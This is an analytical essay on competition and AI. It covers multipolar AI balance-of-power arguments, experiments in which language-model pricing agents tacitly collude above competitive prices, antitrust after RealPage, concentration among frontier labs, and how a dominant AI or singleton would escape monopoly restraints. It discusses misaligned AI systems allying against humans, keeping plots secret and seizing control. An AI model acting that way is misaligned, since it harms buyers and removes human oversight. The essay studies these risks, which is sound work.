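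Patients may not benefit when insurers become stronger. Ho and Lee (2017), in *Insurer Competition in Health Care Markets*, used data on more than a million Californians to simulate removing an insurer from their choices. The remaining insurers gained leverage over hospitals but faced less competition for members. Negotiated hospital prices rose in some markets and fell in others, by as much as 10 percent. Premiums usually rose, and consumers were worse off.

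In simulations, premiums could fall after a small insurer disappeared if an employer negotiated firmly with the remaining insurers. The employer's bargaining replaced the pressure that competing insurers would otherwise have put on premiums. The accuracy of these simulations depends on how well the estimated models behind them describe bargaining, but the results are consistent with the theory that a strong middleman's savings reach the public only if someone makes the middleman pass them on.

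### The case for a balance of power among AI systems

Some people hope that powerful AI systems could restrain one another in a similar way. An AI system is misaligned if its effective goals differ from those of the people it serves. In a multipolar world, which has several AI systems of comparable power, each system stands to lose if a misaligned rival seizes control, so it has a reason to watch that rival, expose its plans and help to stop it. The systems' owners have similar motives, since a company that shows a competitor's model to be dangerous may win the competitor's customers.

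*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) explains why a leading AI system might not be able to turn its lead into permanent control. If it has 40 percent of all power and two rivals have 35 and 25 percent, it can defeat either of them alone but not both together. Experienced players of multiplayer strategy games combine against whoever is ahead, and in Beren's experience these games often settle into two alliances of nearly equal strength. He thinks AI systems could form a lasting oligopoly in the same way. If most of the other systems are aligned and attack is not much easier than defense, a lone misaligned system might also do only limited damage, much as criminals do in a well-run society.

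The leader's rivals have to form a coalition in time to check it. Suppose the leader has 40 percent of the power and its rivals together have 60 percent. If the leader's power doubles every two months and theirs doubles every four, the leader overtakes all of them combined in a little over two months. The argument therefore holds only if the race is close or growth is fairly slow.

The argument is also about whether one system will dominate the others, which is a separate question from what happens to people. In the eighteenth century Russia, Prussia and Austria, each wary of the others becoming too strong, kept the balance by dividing Poland among themselves in three stages. By 1795 Poland no longer existed as a state.

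### How the systems might share the gains instead

Beren notes in a footnote that the AI systems could end their stalemate by dividing everything in proportion to their power. They would have good reason to do so, because if a fight between two equals would destroy 30 percent of what they want, each could expect 35 percent from fighting and 50 percent from an equal split. Stigler's objection applies here too, with people in the place of the shoppers.

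How people fare depends partly on whether any AI system needs their help, and adding another system can make that help less valuable. Suppose two systems each control 45 percent of the resources that would decide a conflict, people control the other 10 percent, and any alliance with more than half can impose its terms. Each system then needs an ally to win, and people would be as useful as the other system. But if there are three systems with 30 percent each, any two have a majority without people, and one system allied with people has only 40 percent.

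Even two systems could ally against people and take half each. People could try to break up the alliance by offering one of them 60 percent, and the other could respond with a better offer. No division is stable, because some pair can always do better by leaving it (in game theory terms, the core is empty). This instability gives people a chance to bargain, but if the two systems take people's 10 percent first, people have nothing left to offer.

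Two AI systems might still fail to agree if each expected the other to break the deal once it grew stronger. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes two common answers. The systems could inspect each other's code, or they might reason so similarly that each could predict the other's cooperation from its own. The essay calls both plausible but unnecessary, and argues that such systems would ally against people for more ordinary reasons.

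The engineer Eric Drexler thinks collusion is far from inevitable. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, lists conditions that make it easier: few participants, similar histories and goals, free communication, repeated dealings in which each can see what the others do, and a plan that works even if some refuse to join. The opposite conditions make it harder. Most of the conditions on his list would also help firms collude to keep prices high.

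How similar the parties are can matter more than how many there are. If ten systems each have a 0.9 probability of keeping a plot secret and decide independently, the probability that all ten keep it secret is about 0.35. If they are copies of one model that always decide alike, the probability is still 0.9.

Drexler's argument is persuasive for AI systems that answer questions under conditions their designers choose. It is less reassuring about a few powerful systems that deal freely with each other in the world, because they would meet several of the conditions for collusion and nobody could be sure of changing those conditions. A system that exposed a plot would give up its share of the proceeds, so it would have a selfish reason to expose it only if people could offer something better or would probably defeat the plot otherwise. Large buyers can break up a cartel by offering a large order,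 and people would need something comparable to offer.

### Companies and governments as opposing powers

For now, the parties that might check one another are mostly AI companies and governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* argues that the United States has no productive and predictable balance between the two, and cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026.

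Each side had real power over the other, but this did not determine whose interests the result would serve. The government's power over the company did not protect people who wanted those limits on military use, but those who think a private company should not set limits for the military may see the same outcome as countervailing power working properly.

The government's position would be much weaker if one company pulled far ahead. *Could a company overpower nations* describes a future in which no other AI system can defend against the leading company's AI, so the police and the military have to rely on that AI for protection. Like the drug buyers who faced a single supplier, the government would then be unable to get better terms through its size alone.

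## Whether AI agents that set prices compete or collude

It is hard to test whether a few powerful AI systems would restrain one another or share the gains, but a narrower version of the question is easier to study. Researchers put AI agents in a simulated market, tell each one to maximize its own profit, and see whether prices settle near the competitive or the monopoly level.

### Learning algorithms and German petrol stations

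Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published the best-known early test in 2020. Their sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price it might charge after each combination of last period's prices. After every period, the program updates its estimate for the price it just charged, using the profit it earned and the highest estimate for the situation it is now in. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one, and does so less often over time.

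Two pricing programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, although they could not communicate and knew nothing about the market beforehand. After the programs had finished learning, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period to find out why neither undercut the other. The other program cut its price in response, and both then returned to their earlier prices over several periods. This resembles the grim trigger strategy that supports tacit collusion in theory, except that the punishment is temporary. With two sellers, profits rose about 85 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The figure fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

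Economists still dispute whether pricing programs collude. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin showed in 2023 that prices can look collusive because the programs have tried too few low prices to learn that undercutting is profitable. Buyers pay the same whether or not the programs are colluding, but a better-informed rival could profitably undercut a seller that had failed to learn, whereas a seller that punishes price cuts would respond with a price war.

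Q-learning is also very slow. Calvano's team considered a program finished only when its choices had not changed for 100,000 periods, which would take more than eleven years if prices were set hourly.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues reported in 2024 that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. Stations without a local rival saw no increase, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just finding better prices. The researchers could not see how the software worked, and they had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in their pricing.

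### Two sellers that use a language model

Language models need no training in a particular market, so a business can start using one at once. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that several airlines already use generative AI pricing tools. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same market that Calvano's team and most later experiments used. A unit costs 1 to make, and the sellers' products are close but imperfect substitutes. If two sellers each choose the best price for a single period, both charge 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92. Researchers call 1.47 the competitive price, but it is already 47 percent above the price of 1 that price takers would charge.

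Each agent saw its own past sales and profits, both sellers' past prices, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions told it to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Over 300 periods, prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts Fish and colleagues tried. Profits nearly reached the monopoly level under the prompt that repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. Prices were lower under the other prompt, which stated that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

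Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and most of those were about avoiding one. To test whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's price by an average of 0.039, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore influence prices, though these changes are small next to the monopoly markup of 0.92.

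The evidence of punishment is weaker. Under the more collusive prompt, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by about 0.01 in the next period, a far milder response than the price wars in the theory of collusion. Fish and colleagues found the main result again with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, so it does not depend on an old model.

### From two sellers to five

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether more sellers would restore competition by running the same market with two to five agents. All the agents used a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and were instructed to value future profits almost as much as current ones. Each number of sellers had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

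Compared with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, average prices were 22 percent higher with two sellers, 36 percent higher with three, 11 percent higher with four and 3 percent higher with five. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, so the last three percentages understate how far prices were above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for this number of sellers | Above that price | Monopoly price |
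|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

By this measure, four sellers charged about as far above the competitive price as two sellers did, and five still charged well above it. The figure for five is slightly too low because those sellers never settled on a common price and Keppo and colleagues reported the lowest price in the final round.

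Buyers did worst with three sellers, who charged the full monopoly price. In experiments with people, by contrast, collusion usually falls sharply when a third seller joins. The monopoly price rises from 1.92 to 2.00 with a third product, but this explains less than half of the increase in what sellers charged. The three sellers may also have settled on 2.00 because it is a round number, which is easy to coordinate on without talking. Since 2.00 is also the monopoly price, the experiment cannot show whether the agents were looking for the most profitable price or a convenient one.

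Five sellers failed to agree on a price, but this is only mildly reassuring because they might need more than 1,000 rounds. Two sellers settled on a price after about 195 rounds, three after 208 and four after 542. A thousand rounds would take almost three years if sellers changed prices daily, but less than 17 hours if they changed them every minute.

Agents that choose quantities show a similar pattern. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) had GPT-4 agents decide how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. With two firms, average prices ranged from 10 percent to more than 80 percent above the level predicted for firms that compete only once. With five firms of different sizes, they were 12 to 32 percent above it. By contrast, groups of four or five people in Huck and colleagues' experiments never colluded. The largest firms run by agents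 held back output, while the smallest produced more than predicted and profited from the high price.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents restricted output deliberately. GPT-4 found the one-shot equilibrium when it played against a program that always gave the best response to its rival's last move, so simple incompetence doesn't explain the restriction. But an agent that can find the best output against a predictable rival may still struggle against another language model. The five-firm result also comes from only three runs.

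### Sellers with different goals, data or models

Real sellers differ more than the agents in these experiments, which usually share a model and a prompt. Keppo and colleagues tested several differences in markets with two sellers:

| Second seller, compared with the first | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| The same | 22% |
| Values only current profit | 10% |
| Cannot see its rival's past prices | 7% |
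| Uses Q-learning and keeps learning | 8% |
| Uses Q-learning but has stopped learning | 2% |
| Uses a model less than half the size | 21% |

The running example shows why access to data matters. If two firms share the monopoly profit under a grim trigger, undercutting gains a firm 800 once and costs it 800 in every later period if its rival notices. If the rival notices only with probability ρ, the lowest discount factor that supports the price of 60 is

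800 / (800 + 800ρ) = 1/(1 + ρ).

This threshold is 0.5 if the rival always notices undercutting, as before, but 0.8 if it notices one time in four. A firm that is unlikely to be caught has to value future profits much more before it will resist undercutting.

A difference in model size delayed collusion to about 458 rounds but did not prevent it. The larger model settled on a high price early and the smaller one learned to follow it, so unequal ability may make coordination easier by making one seller the price leader.

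Differences between sellers also protected buyers much less when Keppo and colleagues switched to a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Two identical patient sellers charged 2.31, above the monopoly price of 1.92. The price was lower when one seller was impatient (2.00) or lacked data (2.09), but still above the monopoly price.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Four sellers used these models in various combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

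| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit captured |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The figure for GPT is negative because its sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left the market, not because the sellers competed. Everyone was worse off than under a cartel.

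Prices depended more on which models the sellers used than on whether they all used the same one. Gemini always opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude at exactly 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped changing, so markets with Gemini sellers tended to settle at a high price.

Prices in the market with one of each model averaged close to the competitive level, which is the most encouraging result for the idea that variety protects buyers. But only half of those runs ended near that level, and three ended near the monopoly price. The GPT seller may also explain much of the result, since markets with GPT sellers rarely settled on any price.

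Lee also found little punishment for undercutting. After the first 30 periods, a Claude seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next period only 18 percent of the time, and a Gemini seller 22 percent. These high prices seem to come more from sellers' reluctance to change price than from a threat of retaliation. The more aggressive DeepSeek sellers took advantage of that reluctance by charging a few cents less, and they earned more than their Claude or Gemini rivals.

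Prices also depend on how a business connects the model to its market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of identical goods, for which the one-shot competitive price was close to cost. Most ordinary learning algorithms reached that price, though some took millions of periods. Language models that were given the full history of their rival's prices and set a new price every period often stayed well above cost. When the models instead received summaries of past results and revised their pricing only every 25 periods, prices moved toward cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing the model and its prompt is not enough.

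### Instructions, penalties and new rivals

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini this instruction, identical sellers charged about 1.04, barely above cost and far below the competitive price. Sellers would earn almost nothing at that price, so they have little reason to give the instruction, and it would be hard for an authority to check whether they had.

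Instructions have worked less well in other studies. *Institutional AI* (2026) found that in markets where agents set quantities, a prompt prohibiting collusion did not reduce it, but a system of enforced rules did. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the more collusive of Fish and colleagues' prompts. Without a remedy, two sellers raised prices 57 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24 percent.

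A financial penalty reduced it to 8 percent. The simulation subtracted expected damages from each seller's profit, and the damages grew with how far and how long prices stayed above the competitive level. The agents had no access to the formula, only to the lower profits that high prices now earned. The third remedy added a seller that charged random prices around 1.47, which pushed the other two sellers' prices below the competitive level for a market with three sellers. Garra ran each version only seven times, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

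Deshpande and Jacobson instead replaced the two largest of their five firms with programs that always chose the most profitable output given what the others had just produced. Prices fell almost to the one-shot prediction. The running example suggests why. If one of two firms holds its output at 20, hoping to share the monopoly profit, such a rival produces 30 and the price falls to 50. The first firm then earns 600, less than the 711 it would earn in Cournot's model, so it has no reason to hold back. But the programs used the formulas for demand and cost, which a regulator usually doesn't know.

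Replacing an agent after collusion has begun may also fail to end it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied agents that checked each other's work rather than set prices. The agents often kept breaking rules together after the reward for it had stopped, and started again with a new partner while the reward lasted.

### The law after RealPage

American antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, so it applies to pricing software most easily when the software passes information between them. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, on this basis in 2024. It alleged that the company used private data from competing landlords to make those recommendations. Under settlement terms that the government published in the Federal Register in 2026, RealPage may train its models on private lease data only if the data are at least 12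 months old.

Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for this approach, but their setup only loosely matches a ban on sharing data. Their agents shared no private data, and the disadvantaged seller could not see its rival's posted prices, which are public in most shops. Keppo and colleagues also withheld this information from only one seller, while a ban would affect all of them.

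The settlement sets no precedent and concerns shared data, so it also leaves open the harder case, in which independent agents reach high prices by watching public prices. There may then be no agreement to prosecute, and the sellers may not even know that it has happened. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude, its answer was no. In May 2026 a Justice Department official warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but a company can fully understand its software and still have made no agreement.

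A law against the conduct itself would have to specify which seller is responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to keep prices high but earned less than its Claude and DeepSeek rivals, which charged slightly less. A rule against leading prices upward would therefore miss the sellers that gained the most, and targeting those sellers instead would penalize them for charging less.

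## How competitive the supply of advanced AI models is

The pricing agents in these experiments ran on models from a handful of competing companies. As of December 2026, the market for these models has a few close rivals at the top and many cheaper followers. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether it will stay that way.

### Leaders and followers

The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the lead changes often. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 161 points against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, ProPakistani reported. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 169. In November, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and then found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it.

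Anthropic has also undercut its own Fable 5 with Claude Opus 5, which is cheaper to run and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A company without rivals would have less reason to release such a model, because most of the buyers would already be its customers.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind closed models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index, compared with three months and 7 points in an earlier measurement. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's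 *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays steady. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate 8 points would take seven months, so a four-month lag suggests that the leaders have recently improved faster than the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a different index. In June the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51. A closed model had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60.

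### Falling prices

A million tokens of input cost $60 with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and $0.10 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports this 600-fold drop and estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.5 years for mid-priced ones. The most expensive models show no clear decline in price, but Du defines that group mainly as models that cost more than $5, so a top model leaves the group if its price falls far enough. For example, OpenAI's 2025 price cut for its best model, from $10 to $1.25, would count as a move to the middle group.

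Falling prices are also weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because a monopolist lowers its price when its costs fall. If demand has a constant elasticity of 2, a monopolist charges twice its marginal cost, so a 600-fold fall in cost produces a 600-fold fall in price. In the running example, however, where demand is a straight line, the monopoly price would never fall below 50.

The effect of a rival's entry is more informative. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its R1 reasoning model for $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $15. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power and not cost. DeepSeek may have had lower costs, but buyers gained a cheap substitute either way. Three months later OpenAI charged $10 for its newer o3, so entry had lowered the price of an existing ability while the next one was still expensive.

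In October 2024 the leading AI companies were barely covering their running costs, according to observers cited in INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of a working paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra. The article compares the market to Bertrand's model, in which price falls to marginal cost. That model assumes each seller can serve the whole market. By June 2026 demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A company already running at capacity has little to gain from undercutting its rivals, so prices may now fall more slowly than costs.

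### Measuring concentration

Regulators usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among five firms scores 2,000.

Cournot's model gives a reason for squaring the shares in the HHI. In the running example, each firm's markup equals its own output. A firm with a large share therefore has a large markup and also sells more units at that markup, so its share counts twice in the average markup per unit sold. That average equals total output times the HHI, with shares written as fractions. Four equal firms sell 64 units in total and have an HHI of 0.25, which gives a markup of 16 and the price of 36 found earlier.

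Du estimates that the HHI for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Most of the drop comes from OpenAI, whose market share fell from 65 to 34 percent, cutting its contribution to the HHI from 4,225 points to 1,156. A market of five equal firms would have about the same HHI as the 2026 market.

These shares are rough. None of Du's three data sets records sales, and Du acknowledges estimating shares from proxies. The choice of proxy can greatly change the HHI. If two companies sell the same number of tokens but one charges ten times as much per token, the HHI is 5,000 by tokens and about 8,350 by revenue. The HHI also depends on which models count as substitutes. Goldstein and Salib count roughly four companies at the frontier. A market with only those four would have an HHI of at least 2,500, whatever their shares.

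Du calls 2,086 "moderately concentrated", but that figure counts as highly concentrated under the current American merger guidelines. Du's label comes from the 2010 guidelines, which set the moderate band at 1,500 to 2,500, as Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines* explains. Under the 2023 guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which restores the line that applied from 1982 to 2010. Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026) reported in July that the agencies had kept the 2023 guidelines under the second Trump administration, and McDermott Will & Schulte's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot* (2026) mentions no replacement in its review of the following three months.

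The difference matters most for acquisitions. In a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100. A merger of firms with shares of a and b percent raises it by 2ab, so OpenAI, at 34 percent, would trigger the presumption by buying a competitor with a 1.5 percent share. The companies can rebut the presumption, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) was unsure whether courts would give market structure as much weight as the agencies do. The presumption doesn't apply to a company that grows without buying others.

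### How easily users switch

OpenAI's share could have fallen because the market grew, even if none of its users left. For example, if OpenAI had 65 of the first 100 customers and 340 of the first 1,000, its share would have fallen from 65% to 34%.

Switching models can be technically simple for software developers. The marketplace OpenRouter, which supplied some of Du's data, offered 318 models through a single service in March 2026. But a business that has built a product around one model has to test the product again with another. Korinek and Vipra expect habit and the effort of learning a new system to keep many users where they are. Goldstein and Salib point out that users can use more than one model. Some like Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and may keep paying for both. This protects smaller companies from losing all their customers to the leader, but it also lets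 each company charge a little more to the people who prefer its model.

### The dispute over natural monopoly

Narechania and Sitaraman believe AI may be a natural monopoly. Korinek and Vipra warn that the market could tip toward one or a few companies. Goldstein and Salib disagree with the natural-monopoly argument on costs and data.

The cost argument rests on the expense of training a model, which was over $100 million for GPT-4 and is estimated at up to $1 billion for its successors. Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training matters only in relation to the size of the market. They compare a training cost of $1 billion with running costs of about $5 billion and OpenAI's expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025. On those figures, one company could serve the market for $6 billion and two could do so for $7 billion. One company is cheaper, so the market meets the textbook definition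 of a natural monopoly if the two models are interchangeable, but the extra $1 billion is a modest price for having a competitor.

The $1 billion excludes much of what a company must spend to remain a leader. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) model an industry in which buyers compare each AI system with its rivals, so a leader that stops investing loses value quickly. Goldstein and Salib attribute the frontier companies' current losses mainly to spending on research and growth. If a company must keep up that spending to avoid falling behind, the spending is a fixed cost, and the market can support fewer leaders than Goldstein and Salib's figures imply.

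Their best argument is that followers don't need to spend as much as the leader. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, matching GPT-4, which cost $100 million to train in March 2023, would have cost about $16 million by the end of 2024. DeepSeek then reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. Ability also rises slowly with computing power. If a model's error rate is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power makes only 12 percent more errors.

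Later evidence supports them on training costs. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Du's data put OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, at 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan credits most of the recent progress to better methods. These methods spread when companies publish them, but a leader that keeps them secret may be harder to follow than one that leads by buying more chips.

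The argument about data has held up less well. Narechania expected popular models to collect more data from users, improve, and so attract more users. Zhang and Zhang find that this loop produces a single winner only if companies learn from new data faster than old data loses its value. As a simplified example, suppose a company's 10-point lead brings in enough data to add 3 points a year, while aging data takes away 2. The lead keeps growing. If it instead gained 2 points a year and lost 3, it would shrink until it disappeared.

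Goldstein and Salib think user data now matters very little because companies improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. The scarce input is well-designed problems, which a company can make without any users. By Du's estimate, OpenAI had the largest market share in early 2026, yet Anthropic took the lead in June, which is hard to explain if user data determines which company leads. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again if models have to learn jobs by watching people do them.

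Chips and skilled researchers remain scarce, and Korinek and Vipra worry that early leaders have already secured much of the supply. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, according to *The Epoch Brief*, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Chatham House expects governments that distrust foreign suppliers to pay for alternatives at home, which could add competitors, but it counts access to investment and infrastructure among the main barriers they face. These constraints leave room for only a few companies at the frontier, though many can compete a few months behind it.

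### Models that companies keep to themselves

Both sides of this dispute rely mostly on public models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees doubt the companies can release the strongest ones safely.

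The measured lag of open-weight models therefore understates how far ahead the leaders are. If a company's internal model is six months ahead of its public one, a follower that is four months behind the public model is ten months behind the internal one. Secrecy can also slow followers. They can train their own models on a public model's answers, a leak that Zhang and Zhang include among the limits on a developer's control, but they cannot query a model that only the company can use.

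A company can use an unreleased model to help build its next one, though holding a model back would be an odd way to exploit a monopoly because the model earns nothing from customers. Korinek and Vipra call this use an intelligence feedback loop and warn that it could let one company pull far ahead. This is now the strongest argument that the market will tip, because neither cheap imitation nor reinforcement learning counters it. However, Axios describes two companies with such models, so each still faces a competitor.

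### What market power would do to wages

Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but competition holds their profits to about 1 percent of revenue. Most of the gains would go to the rest of the economy, although they admit that a monopoly elsewhere, such as one in chipmaking, could capture them instead.

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, examine what happens if AI companies keep those gains. In their model, a country imports AI from a foreign supplier. Firms in one sector use it to replace their unskilled workers, who move into the other sector and push down wages there. Firms either adopt AI fully or not at all, so a higher fee for AI makes goods more expensive without bringing back any jobs, unless it is high enough to make firms abandon AI. This differs from what economists usually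 expect, which is that a higher price for a technology helps the workers it displaces because firms use less of it.

A simplified calculation shows how much the fee can matter. Suppose people spend half their income on each sector, AI sold at cost halves the first sector's unit cost, and displaced workers' wages fall by 20 percent. If unskilled wages were half of the old unit cost, the unit cost of the old method falls from 100 to 90. A monopolist can therefore raise the fee for AI until the unit cost with AI is also 90.

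| | Price of the first sector's goods | Cost of living | Displaced workers' real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI supplied at cost | 50 | 71 | 113 |
| AI supplied by a monopolist | 90 | 95 | 84 |

Displaced workers gain more as consumers than they lose in pay when AI is cheap, but they lose on balance when a monopolist supplies it. Competition doesn't guarantee a good result, however. If their wages fell by more than about 29 percent, displaced workers would be worse off even with AI sold at cost, and in the full model their real wages typically fall. A monopolist's higher price can then lower their real wages further, a combination Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm".

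The supplier can also charge each firm a fixed access fee, which reduces the number of firms and therefore variety. If a government caps only the usage fee, the supplier can raise the access fee instead, so Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a regulator has to limit both. They assume that the supplier's profits leave the country. If the profits went to its residents, national income would fall less, but displaced workers would benefit only if they received a share.

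Open-weight models limit what a supplier can charge for any task those models can do, because firms can switch to them instead of going back to the old method. The monopolist's row therefore applies mainly to tasks that only the leading closed models can do. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by the current lag, most of those tasks would have a cheaper alternative within a year.

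## How a single dominant AI would differ from an ordinary monopolist

Several companies compete to supply the most capable AI models, but one of them, or one AI system acting for itself, might eventually gain a large lead over the rest. An ordinary monopolist does limited harm because it depends on other people and answers to a government, but a dominant AI might do neither.

### What restrains an ordinary monopolist

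The most basic restraint on an ordinary monopolist is that buyers can refuse to buy. The lone firm in the running example could take the whole gain from trade by charging every buyer the most that buyer would pay, but it cannot make anybody worse off than if it didn't exist.

How much this protects people depends on what they can do without the firm. A household might pay up to 60 a month for piped water because fetching water from the river takes time it values at 60. If the water company fences off the river, it can charge 90, leaving the household 30 worse off than before the company came. Dominant firms also remove alternatives when they buy or exclude rivals, but usually in one market at a time. An AI or an owner that controlled most of the world's land, energy and computers could remove the alternatives to almost everything it sold.

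An ordinary monopolist also needs people. Its workers can strike, resign or report it to the authorities, and it earns nothing if its customers have no money. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that elites have always depended on other people's labor, which gave them a reason to accept democratic institutions and public education. Capable AI and robots could end that dependence, though Carvalho presents this as a tail risk.

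An ordinary monopolist is also subject to courts and police. A judge can order Google to share its data because Google cannot defeat the US government. A government that relied on one company's AI for defense would be in a much weaker position to enforce such an order. Carvalho adds that AI companies could pressure whole countries by cutting off access to their AI, which would work like a national strike.

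If all these restraints failed, the result would be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. Today a badly run country may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, learn from better-run neighbors or face invasion. Bostrom points out that none of these correctives would exist under a bad singleton. A singleton might also last forever, whereas new technology often ends an ordinary monopoly, as trucks ended the railroads' monopoly.

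The restraints on an ordinary monopolist would probably not all fail at once for a dominant AI. An AI that far surpassed people at research and planning but had few robots would still need people to run power stations and repair its computers. If a company owned the AI, police could still arrest the company's managers. The comparison with monopoly becomes less accurate as the AI or its owner depends less on anyone else.

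### Why efficiency is no protection

Economists speak of perfect price discrimination when a seller charges every buyer the most that buyer would pay. Real firms can only approximate this by sorting buyers into groups. Suppose the firm in the running example can tell which buyers value the good at 80 or more, at 60 to 80 and at 40 to 60, and charges these groups 80, 60 and 40. It sells 20 units to each group, and since a unit costs 20 to make, it earns 20 × 60 + 20 × 40 + 20 × 20 = 2,400, compared with 1,600 at a single price. With more groups, it earns even more:

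| Number of different prices | Units sold | Firm's profit | Buyers' gain | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 3 | 60 | 2,400 | 600 | 200 |
| 9 | 72 | 2,880 | 288 | 32 |
| One for each buyer | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |

As a monopolist learns more about its buyers, the market becomes more efficient but the buyers become worse off. An AI that talked with people every day could know far more than any shop does about what they would pay.

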